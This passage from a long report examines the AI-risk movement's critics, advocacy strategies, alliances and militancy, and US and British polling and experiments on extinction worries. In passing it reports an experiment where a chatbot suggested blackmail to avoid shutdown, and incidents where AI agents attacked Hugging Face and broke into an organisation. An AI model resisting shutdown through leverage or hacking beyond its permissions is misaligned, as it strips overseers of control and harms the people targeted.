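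In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply to Torres, Brennan accepts that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions they rarely notice. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths, but both believe that human minds are not special and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all of them, when plenty of effective altruists fear AI without wanting to become posthuman.

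Brennan also accuses Torres of confusing thought experiments with plans. Philosophers in the movement have asked whether a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh many certain deaths, but Brennan sees little evidence that anyone has acted on such a conclusion. Members have a phrase, "getting off the crazy train", for refusing to follow an argument to a monstrous conclusion. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual, because someone who thinks AI may kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it whether or not they have a theory about future generations.

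The historical argument is strongest for the founders of AI companies, whose contacts and stated beliefs are on record. It is much weaker for everyone else who now fears AI, and it can't establish whether the fear is justified. Even so, it has made cooperation harder. Brennan points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres is closer to Yudkowsky on that question than Amodei is, but the two sides are unlikely to campaign together while one accuses the other of reviving eugenics.

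*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed a network of more than 6,000 papers and also found that safety and ethics researchers mostly connect within their own fields, with only fragile links between the two. The analysis shows this separation but not its cause, which could be hostility, different training or different conferences. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own intellectual community outside universities left behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths.

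Later papers cite the two First Monday papers in support of quite different arguments. *Whose Safety?* cites both to argue that the field's origins make it ill-suited to deal with racism. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* uses Ahmed's study to propose a remedy, a code that would require researchers to publish their materials and let outsiders check their claims. Neither citing paper adds its own fieldwork on the community, so they show how far the critique has spread but do not independently confirm it.

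### From elites to the public

Members avoided publicity partly because they worried that talk of an all-powerful machine would make people want to build one. Transformer's April 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies* concedes that this worry had some merit. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which warned of the danger, also helped inspire the founding of OpenAI.

The movement's picture of the future may have encouraged the same habit, since people who leave the public out of their forecasts are likely to leave it out of their plans. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) examines two scenarios in which humans gradually lose control of society. He finds that in both, people slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although new technologies have often provoked organised resistance. The paper is theoretical and covers two scenarios, and many members of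 the movement have never held such a view.

Quiet persuasion worked for a while. The policy commentator Anton Leicht writes in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that in 2023 politicians knew they didn't understand AI and welcomed anyone who could explain it. Safety advocates offered them expert briefings that included their warnings. The clearest success was in Britain, where advocates' repeated meetings with Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, led to the AI Safety Institute and the first AI safety summit.

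Leicht wrote after the Paris summit of February 2025, where governments dropped the emphasis on safety. He gives two reasons why the experts' role as advisers had stopped working. Politicians now believed they understood AI, and the experts no longer looked neutral, because an aide could quickly find out which side they had taken on California's SB 1047.

Without that role, he argues, the movement had little leverage. Voters told pollsters they liked safety rules but did not rank them among their priorities. Republicans associated the rules with Joe Biden, and Democrats did not care enough to fight for them. The parties could make quiet deals only on cheap measures, which ruled out slowing AI because it is expensive.

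Leicht's description of Washington in early 2025 was convincing, but parts of it are now out of date. He saw little hope that Democrats would make AI safety a priority in 2026, but by that December some of the most ambitious proposals in Congress came from Democrats. He accepted that an accident could change the politics, though he thought it unwise to wait for one.

The Center for AI Policy tried a middle course, lobbying Congress openly about catastrophic risk. It wanted a licensing system for advanced AI, with independent audits and emergency powers for the government. In two years its staff held 406 meetings with congressional staffers and persuaded three offices to change draft bills, in one case to give safety officials more financial independence. It closed in 2025 when it ran out of money.

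A former staff member blamed the closure partly on the center and partly on its funders. The center had hired too quickly and put people in jobs that did not suit them, and two members of the founding team left early amid disagreements about its direction. Funders set a very high bar for advocacy, which received less than 3% of the money spent on AI safety. The funders feared that a clumsy campaign would turn AI into a partisan issue or lock in bad rules. The staff member thought AI would become a political issue whatever the movement did, and admitted that nobody really knew how much the center had achieved.

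Other groups were already bypassing Congress. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, tech donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on getting elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and some organisations were now paying for videos. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British campaign group, received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration with an established creator got 1.6 million, and a ControlAI-sponsored episode of the science show SciShow got 1.8 million.

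These figures measure the audience that ControlAI paid to reach. Most of those viewers already followed the creator, and a view doesn't show that the viewer was persuaded or even watched to the end. Hank Green, who made the SciShow deal, told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill us.

The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley takes a slower approach. It supports about a dozen video makers for eight weeks, and they must devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. These can include job losses as well as extinction. Many of the fellows are new to the subject. Janet Oganah, a fellow whose audience is about 70% women, mainly covers work. She told the newspaper that being in San Francisco makes you notice "who is not in the room". The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on its own media programme.

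Popular media also reward exaggeration. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. The detail was real, but a movement that depends on its reputation for careful reasoning takes a risk when it promotes the most frightening details.

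Street protests remain small. About 300 people joined PauseAI's largest march so far, in London in February 2026. A month later, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco for a protest called Stop the AI Race. Transformer described the crowd as mostly men, nearly all white, and carrying signs that an outsider would struggle to understand. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project was abandoned. Signing a petition takes far less effort than marching, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But unlike the marchers, the petitioners had a specific project to oppose and a local authority that could stop it.

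### The dispute over allies

Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First thinks the movement has no choice but to join forces with people who are angry about data centres, lost jobs or what chatbots do to children. He told Transformer that Congress will eventually pass something on AI, and that whichever groups have organised voters behind them will shape it. He sees lost jobs and surveillance as results of the same problem that worries the movement, which is that a few unaccountable people are building whatever they like.

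John Sherman, a former television producer who now runs the AI Risk Network, makes a more practical argument. He describes a family in Ohio whose father is uneasy about AI at work, whose son spends hours on ChatGPT, and whose local school will have a data centre next door. They have several reasons to distrust AI companies, none of which is extinction. Sherman's main fear is extinction, but he thinks the movement has to "take side roads to get to the destination". British campaigners can point to the Online Safety Act as a precedent. After a teenager, Molly Russell, died and a coroner found that online content had contributed, public anger about one platform helped to produce the Act, which covers far more than the harm that prompted it.

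Leicht fears that the movement would lose its central concern along the way. He told Transformer that causes that attract many supporters, such as a ban on new data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. In his essay he called them "poisoned wins". If a badly drafted state law drives a few start-ups out of business, opponents can blame the safety movement and will bring it up again when a more important bill comes along. He would prefer to protect the movement's two main assets, the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation.

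His objection is strong because the allies can get what they want without making AI any safer. Residents who block a data centre have succeeded even if the company builds it in the next state. In June 2026 Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders each proposed giving the public a share in AI companies. That might satisfy someone who resents billionaires, but it would also give the government a reason to want the companies to grow.

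On the other hand, Leicht's own diagnosis helps his opponents. If the movement is weak because voters don't rank AI safety among their priorities, it needs people who already care about something close to it. Transformer also reports a complaint from Akshyae Singh, a co-founder of the Frame Fellowship, that people in the field rarely act without firm proof that something will work. No one can prove that a broad coalition would work before somebody has built one. (Experiments can at least test whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about present harms, and vice versa.)

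The 2026 elections offered a partial test. Gage treats the AI safety camp and the AI populists as separate factions with their own backers and campaign groups, which suggests that they have worked side by side without merging. She reports that voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures that November, so the anger that McCoy and Sherman want to harness exists and can win votes. But the measures dealt only with the data centres themselves, and winning them did not make AI models safer.

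### Militants and moderates

A movement's militant wing can help its moderates by making them look reasonable, or hurt them by giving opponents something to condemn. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect. In the AI debate, a few episodes are the only evidence for either outcome.

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk. He had also reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous couple of years, though that is weak evidence of how close he was to the group. Within two days, police arrested two more people over shots fired at the same house,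 then released them while the investigation continued. They reportedly had no connection with the first suspect.

PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns" the attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment. Some industry figures still blamed the inflammatory language of "doomers", including Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer. Many people on social media cheered the attack. In Transformer's view, most of them were outsiders who resented rich executives and had no particular interest in superintelligence. If so, extinction warnings don't explain the cheering, though they may have influenced the suspect.

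Some organisations had already tried to distance themselves from violent language. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman just over two weeks after hiring him as its director of public engagement. Podcast clips had surfaced in which he said people should respond to the AI race by going to the labs and burning them down. He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. The center said such statements did not reflect its values.

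Transformer argues that organising people makes violence less likely, because it gives them something else to do with their anger. It cites the climate movement, which has warned of disaster for decades without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. The comparison is reassuring but imperfect, because climate campaigners seldom claim that a handful of named people will soon kill everyone on Earth, and someone who believes this may be harder to talk out of violence. The AI-risk movement's leaders can tell followers that violence would be wrong and would fail, but they can't easily play down the stakes without giving up their central claim.

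There is less evidence that militants have helped. A company head who asks for outside inspectors looks moderate next to someone who wants to ban superintelligence, and Amodei won agreement from rivals in September 2026. But he attributed his change of position to AI's progress and the July hacking incident, and nothing shows that Altman or Musk agreed because they feared something worse.

### How far to trust insiders

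Almost everyone in these disputes has an interest in the answer. Sherman and Singh run outreach projects and say the movement needs more outreach. Leicht, who writes for policy specialists, wants to protect the influence of experts. The former employee of the Center for AI Policy ended by asking readers to donate to similar work. Their explanations of why the movement succeeded or failed may still be right, but they need independent evidence.

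Admissions that hurt the speaker's own case are more convincing. The same former employee at first assumed that funders opposed advocacy in general, but after talking to people who knew the funders, concluded that the center's own mistakes had mattered more than they had seemed to. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and prominent member of the movement, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many in the movement risked being "too cozy with AI companies".

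The charge that the movement is insular is well supported because people who otherwise disagree have made it. Ahmed made it as a critic. Leicht, who wants to keep the expert strategy, told Transformer that there was a "huge epistemic gap" between insiders and everyone else, and that he had no solution. In a survey from around 2024, 17 prominent AI safety experts were asked about their community's biggest mistakes, and their main complaints were that it was too insular and argued too theoretically. The sample was small and the question called for criticism, but the experts had little to gain by choosing insularity.

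Richard Ngo, who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, said that outsiders find it hard to trust the movement's stated motives when those motives lead to the same results as "deliberate power-seeking". Daniel Filan compared the situation to the three biggest oil companies all having been founded by people worried about climate change.

Insiders are least reliable about their own influence. A count of meetings, such as the Center for AI Policy's 406, shows how hard a group worked, but only the officials it met could say what difference the meetings made. It is also hard to tell how much advocates influenced Sunak. Leicht credits them with the British institute and summit, but ChatGPT had just drawn worldwide attention to AI, and Sunak, who wanted Britain to lead on it, might have done much the same without them.

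## Opinion polls: belief, worry and priority

Anton Leicht complained that voters like AI safety rules but don't rank them among their priorities. Polls suggest he was right, at least until the middle of 2026. They also show that the public's fear of extinction has changed much less than the movement's fortunes in Washington. In the longest comparable series of American polls, the share of respondents concerned that AI could end the human race stayed between 36% and 46% from April 2023 to April 2026.

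### The longest series

Most surveys about AI capture a single moment, and Our World in Data notes that comparable figures over many years are rare. On extinction, the best exception comes from the polling firm YouGov. On 3 April 2023, twelve days after the pause letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". It has since put essentially the same question to new samples:

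| Date of survey | Sample | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 US adult citizens | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 US adults | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 US adults | – | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 US adult citizens | 16% | 27% | 43% |
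| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 US adult citizens | 18% | 27% | 45% |

Concern had fallen to 43% when YouGov (2023) asked again that November. It was lowest, at 36%, around the start of December 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*. YouGov (2025) then found a rise from 37% to 43% in the three months to June 2025, and YouGov (2026) found 45% the following spring. The smaller surveys have margins of error of three or four points, so a difference of a point or two could be sampling error. The seven-point fall during 2024 and the later nine-point rise are too large for chance alone to explain.

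The fall in concern fits the movement's political reversal, but concern was already rising again in June 2025, when the White House was hostile to the movement and the industry wanted a ten-year bar on state AI laws. By April 2026, three months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, it was back near its 2023 level. The incidents of that summer may have frightened people further, but they did not start the rise. The series has long gaps, including all of autumn 2025, so it can't show whether the disappointment over GPT-5 reduced concern.

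YouGov worried that its first poll might have alarmed people before asking them about extinction, because it had first asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence and then quoted the pause letter's warning of "profound risks". A few days later, it ran another poll that dropped the intelligence question, moved the pause question after the extinction one, and asked about eight other threats to humanity as well. The new poll also let people say that AI could not possibly end the human race, which 10% did, and asked only the others how concerned they were. The total who were concerned was again 46%. This is reassuring for the later surveys, because in April 2026 people answered more than 20 questions about AI, including one about deadly force, before the one about extinction.

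The word "concerned" is a bigger problem. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may reasonably be very concerned because the outcome would be terrible, while someone who thinks extinction fairly likely may consider it too distant to worry about. The series therefore tracks worry, and can't show how many people accept the movement's argument that a catastrophe is likely.

By September 2026 the worry had also become partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023. Among conservatives the share was 44%, almost unchanged from 45% in 2023. Overall concern had probably risen since 2023, unless moderates had become less worried, but almost none of the increase came from conservatives. Funders wary of public advocacy had feared a split like this, though Trump's attacks on the movement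 and the Democrats' bills could have caused it without any advocacy campaign.

### From 27% to 73%

Other pollsters have asked about extinction in their own words, with very different results. The lowest recent figure comes from a survey of registered voters by the magazine The Argument, which its director of political data discusses in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). The highest is in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. A Yahoo and YouGov survey, covered in Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025), and the Politico poll of September 2026 fall in between. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) describes how the research firm Public First carried out the Politico poll.

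| Poll | Date and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo and YouGov | 23–27 October 2025, 1,770 US adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico and Public First | 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 US adults | How great a risk AI poses of destroying humanity | 63% at least a moderate risk |
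| Quinnipiac | September 2026, US adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Differences between the questions explain most of the apparent change across these four figures, in which belief halves by June 2026 and then nearly triples by the end of September. People can be concerned about a possible threat to survival without predicting that humanity will go extinct. Quinnipiac also interviews people by telephone, and only about 2% of them gave no answer, whereas 18% of YouGov's online respondents in April 2026 said they were not sure. Excluding those unsure respondents raises concern in the YouGov survey from 45% to about 54%.

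The Politico result depends heavily on whether people who saw a moderate risk are counted. Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* ("Americans believe AI could destroy humanity") gives the full breakdown. Of the 2,064 adults, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk, 26% a moderate one, 15% a very small one and 7% none, while 15% didn't know. The headline figure of 63% includes the 26% in the middle of the scale and falls to 37% without them. Politico's own summary, quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, was that 63% say AI "could destroy humanity one day", which is accurate if "could" isn't read as "will". The interviews began the day after Amodei published his first essay, in a week when current and former Anthropic staff gave many warnings, so some of the worry may have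 been a reaction to the news.

The party gap in the Politico poll was much smaller than the gap between liberals and conservatives in YouGov's. About 61% of people on the right and 70% on the left saw at least a moderate risk, and 17% of each side were almost certain. According to The Blaze, Politico's pollsters sorted people by how they had voted in 2024, while YouGov compared liberals with conservatives. These groups overlap but are not the same, and people may also be less divided when they rate risk on a scale than when they are asked about their feelings.

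Respondents risk nothing by agreeing, and some seem to agree with almost anything alarming. In YouGov's second survey of April 2023, 25% were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race, and one in ten were concerned about all nine threats on the list. Earlier in the same survey, only 43% were concerned about human extinction in general, fewer than the 46% who were concerned about extinction caused by AI. These answers are inconsistent, because human extinction in general includes extinction caused by AI. YouGov suggests that mentioning a possible cause makes people more likely to say they are concerned, and calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of rating a specific event as more likely than a general one that includes it. Something similar may explain why 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race in YouGov's *Vast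 majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*.

The Yahoo survey has a similar oddity. In it, 53% thought AI likely to destroy humanity, and 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. The two figures add up to 114%, so at least 14% of people must have called both likely. Both could be true, since a machine less intelligent than humans could still destroy humanity if it controlled nuclear weapons, but the movement's argument is that the danger comes from machines more intelligent than us.

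Quinnipiac asked more directly what people feared, two months after a swarm of AI agents had broken into a real organisation. It found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Many of the 73% who worried about human survival may therefore have had terrorists, governments or criminals in mind. On these figures, the movement's distinctive fear, a loss of control over AI, is the greater concern for only a minority.

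### The general mood

Most polls about AI do not mention extinction, but they show growing concern about the technology. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that in June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% were more excited than concerned. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the increase in concern came in the first two years, while concern among adults under 30 has kept rising. Gallup (2026) also found that the share of people under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

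Concern about jobs is one reason Americans have become more pessimistic about AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 55% of Americans said in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%, and it reached 81% among the youngest adults.

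The share expecting AI to do more harm than good was 55% in March and 53% in September, after the Hugging Face attack, the resignation at Anthropic and Amodei's call for a slowdown. These alarming events seem to have had no effect on it. This is not very surprising, because the question is about daily life, and the hacking of a website for AI developers changed little for most people. But it does mean that pessimism about AI is poor evidence of support for the movement.

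A group that worries more about extinction can also be more hopeful about AI's effect on society. In 2023, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Two years later, people who used AI at least weekly were much more hopeful than others about its effect, with 51% expecting it to be positive and 27% negative. These were different surveys, so they don't show that the same individuals hold both views. But many people inside AI companies do, and some of their customers may too.

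A HarrisX poll from July 2026, in which 56% were favourable to AI, looks like an outlier among these polls. The result may just reflect what people think of when asked if they are "favourable". In YouGov's April survey, 46% expected AI to affect society negatively and 31% positively, but people were almost evenly split about its effect on their own lives, at 28% negative and 31% positive. Someone who likes using a chatbot for help with letters may tell one pollster that they are favourable to AI and another that it will harm the country. In Quinnipiac's polling, the share who had used AI to research something rose from 37% to 51% in the same year that expectations of harm grew.

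### Slow down, but don't stop

Most Americans support regulating AI in general, but they are much less sure about the details. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and in April YouGov found that 75% wanted more regulation. When YouGov asked whether the federal government should be able to block state AI laws, the question that had split Congress for a year, 40% were opposed, 31% were in favour and 30% didn't know.

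A pause has also been popular since the movement first asked for one. On 3 April 2023, 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development and 13% opposed it. YouGov suspected that its question, which quoted the pause letter's fears but none of its critics, had tilted the result. In its next survey it gave each person one of three versions at random:

| Version of the question | Support | Oppose |
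|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| The letter's warning only, as on 3 April | 61% | 19% |
| The letter's warning and its critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that wording made little difference, but with only about 330 people per version, the experiment could have missed an effect of several percentage points. The largest change appeared when YouGov repeated the original version about a week later and support fell from 69% to 61%. Publicity around the letter may have affected support more than the wording did.

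In September 2026, a Politico poll found that 48% supported pausing AI development and 31% supported continuing it. Support for a pause was lower than in 2023, but the questions differed too much to show whether opinion had changed. The 2023 question was about a six-month pause on "some kinds" of AI development, while Politico's offered continued development as the alternative. In a Quinnipiac poll that month with four choices, 47% chose the middle option of having AI companies slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported the same preference for slowing development without ending it.

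On this evidence, the public's views are closer to Amodei's than to MIRI's, but most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, who gave the most prominent warnings of 2026. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74% said they had little or no trust in these leaders, and only 3% had a lot. The polls measure how widely people share the movement's fear, but none asked whether people trust the movement itself, which is an important part of its standing.

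### Belief without priority

Worry about extinction is common but rarely intense. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 18% of respondents were very concerned that AI would end the human race. More were very concerned about each of the fifteen other possible results of AI in the survey, including misleading fake videos (63%), a decline of human oversight in decisions (57%), lost jobs (45%) and the reinforcement of society's biases (37%, the lowest of the fifteen). The high figure for human oversight may be encouraging for the movement, though many respondents were probably thinking of automated decisions such as loan refusals.

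The Argument's poll allows a direct comparison of belief and priority, because it asked the same voters about both. Out of every 100 registered voters:

- 27 thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.
- 25 thought so but did not put AI among their two most important issues.
- 2, the difference between those figures, thought so and did put it there.
- 6 put AI among their top two issues for any reason.

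About nine in ten of the people who expected extinction (25 out of 27) therefore gave priority to something else. Only about 2 of the 6 voters who gave AI priority thought extinction likely. Because of rounding, that share could be anywhere from a quarter to nearly a half, but most of these voters apparently did not expect extinction and may not have been worried about it.

People may tell pollsters they expect humanity to end and still vote on the price of petrol for several reasons. Some probably don't believe it in the way they believe their rent is due, and gave that answer because they were asked. Others may believe it but see nothing a politician could do, and many may expect it to happen long after they are dead. Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. They point out that voters opposed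 banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, where AI has already changed the work most.

If they are right, priority could change quickly. Jain compares AI with abortion, where polls showed that overturning Roe v. Wade was unpopular but did not reveal how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. Yank-Jacobs worries that it would take a crisis to change priorities on AI. The Hugging Face attack, a few weeks after the poll, was a crisis for the industry but directly affected few voters.

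The later polls don't settle whether priorities changed. Politico and Quinnipiac measured worry in September without asking people to rank AI against other issues. NBC's exit poll in November came closer to measuring priority, with 56% of voters calling AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But voters could call any number of issues major, while the question behind the earlier 6% figure limited them to their top two, so the rise from 6% to 56% doesn't mean that salience grew ninefold. The exit poll also covered only people who voted. AI's salience very likely grew after an autumn of headlines about it, but the exit poll can't show how much of any growth came from fear of extinction.

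### Data centres

In late March 2026, Quinnipiac found that 65% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their community and 24% favoured it, with majorities opposed across the groups it surveyed. The poll came around the time of the petition in Pennsylvania, but it cannot show whether opinion turned in February and March. Quinnipiac could compare its results on jobs and daily life with those from April 2025, but it gave no earlier figure for data centres. People may have been opposed for some time without anyone noticing.

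Quinnipiac offered opponents three practical reasons, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. None of the three concerned what the data center's computers would do, so a person who opposed it because it might train a superintelligence had no way to say so. Still, the high figures for electricity and water make it unlikely that many opponents were worried only about extinction. Supporters' reasons were just as practical, with 77% citing jobs.

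Public anger about data centres lasted. In a September Associated Press poll, reported by Common Dreams, about 60% of voters supported limits on new data centres, regardless of party. Concern about AI's effect on the environment was much more partisan, with about two-thirds of Democrats and four in ten Republicans extremely or very concerned. People can evidently want fewer data centres without sharing environmentalists' reasons, let alone the existential-risk movement's. In November, voters also opposed data centres in nearly all the local ballot measures on the subject.

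Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* compared the Politico result with this opposition to data centres and called them "two distinct channels" rather than two expressions of the same hostility. The difference in reasons supports this. Separate poll totals can't show whether the people who fear extinction are also the ones who oppose data centres. Testing that would require asking the same people about both and controlling for their general dislike of AI. The answer matters for the dispute over allies because Alex McCoy and John Sherman are counting on people drawn in by one issue to take an interest in the other.

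### Beyond American panels

YouGov draws its samples from people who have signed up to take surveys online, then weights them to resemble the population. Weighting can correct for too many graduates or too few young people, but it can't fully correct for other differences between people who join survey panels and people who don't. This is less of a problem for the trend than for the level, since the same bias is probably present each time. Quinnipiac calls random telephone numbers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports results from a randomly sampled panel that was asked the same questions about AI in early spring and summer 2026. If Annenberg keeps repeating these questions, it will provide a sounder series than any available so far.

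Nearly all of these polls are also American, which limits what a movement that wants a worldwide treaty can conclude from them. Britain has an older series than the United States, but it asks a different question. Since 2016, YouGov has asked Britons to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. Only 5% chose robots or artificial intelligence in 2016. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports a jump in 2023, after ChatGPT and the Center for AI Safety's statement. Even then, a large majority of Britons did not choose AI.

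This question is harder to agree with casually than one about concern, because people have to leave something out. The British rise is therefore good evidence that the events of 2023 changed some minds, though it doesn't show how much of the change was due to the extinction statement and how much to the technology itself. When YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 American citizens a similar question in August 2025, 55% chose nuclear war and 34% chose climate change, two long-established fears that compete with AI for people's concern.

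In September 2026, after another week of warnings from the industry, YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. Worry was thus growing in both Britain and the United States, where people read many of the same English-language headlines. British and American polls don't show what people think in China, whose cooperation would be needed for a worldwide halt.

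## Experiments on how people respond to extinction warnings

Polls show how many people worry about extinction, but not whether the movement's warnings made them worry. Randomised experiments can test this by assigning people to different messages by chance. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the messages probably caused the difference. Other designs are less reliable. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard book talk in March 2026. The talk may well have changed minds, but people who choose to attend such a talk aren't typical, and some may have guessed which answers the organisers hoped for.

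The experiments so far address two disputes. The movement's critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now, and its members disagree about which warnings will get the public to act.

### The distraction argument

In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper replying to it, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk are not constructive, whereas serious discussion of "actual risks" is. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) made a similar case in The Intercept two days after Amodei called for a slowdown. Lennard wrote that talk of existential risk was a "highly convenient" way to avoid dealing with known harms, whatever the executives really believed. She found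 the timing suspicious, because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

The argument has four premises:

1. Warnings about extinction receive a lot of attention.
2. Attention is limited, so people who think about extinction think less about present harms.
3. When present harms get less attention, governments and companies do less about them.
4. Present harms are real and extinction is speculative, so the exchange is a bad one.

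The first premise was plausible in 2023, when the subject reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. The fourth restates the basic disagreement between the movement and the AI ethics camp, which no survey can settle. The second is a testable prediction about how people think.

Some critics propose a different mechanism, in which the warnings distract from present harms by increasing hype and investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs this argument and replies that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since its success attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed made people more worried about existential risk. The paper accepts that technology executives can distract from present harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves, but it questions whether talk of extinction made those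 executives prominent.

### Testing the second premise

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether extinction warnings reduce concern about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments with 10,800 participants, all recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

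Participants in three groups saw five news headlines with their opening text. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would respond to the content and not the style. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and what impact they would have.

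The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings. The P value is the probability of an effect at least as large as the one measured if the headlines made no difference, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, they adjusted the P values upwards to allow for chance results.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted P value |
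|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability of causing immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
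| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings for those harms would have fallen, but only one did. In May, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger June experiment didn't reproduce this drop. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true effect in June was between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a slight distraction is possible, but one as large as in May is unlikely.

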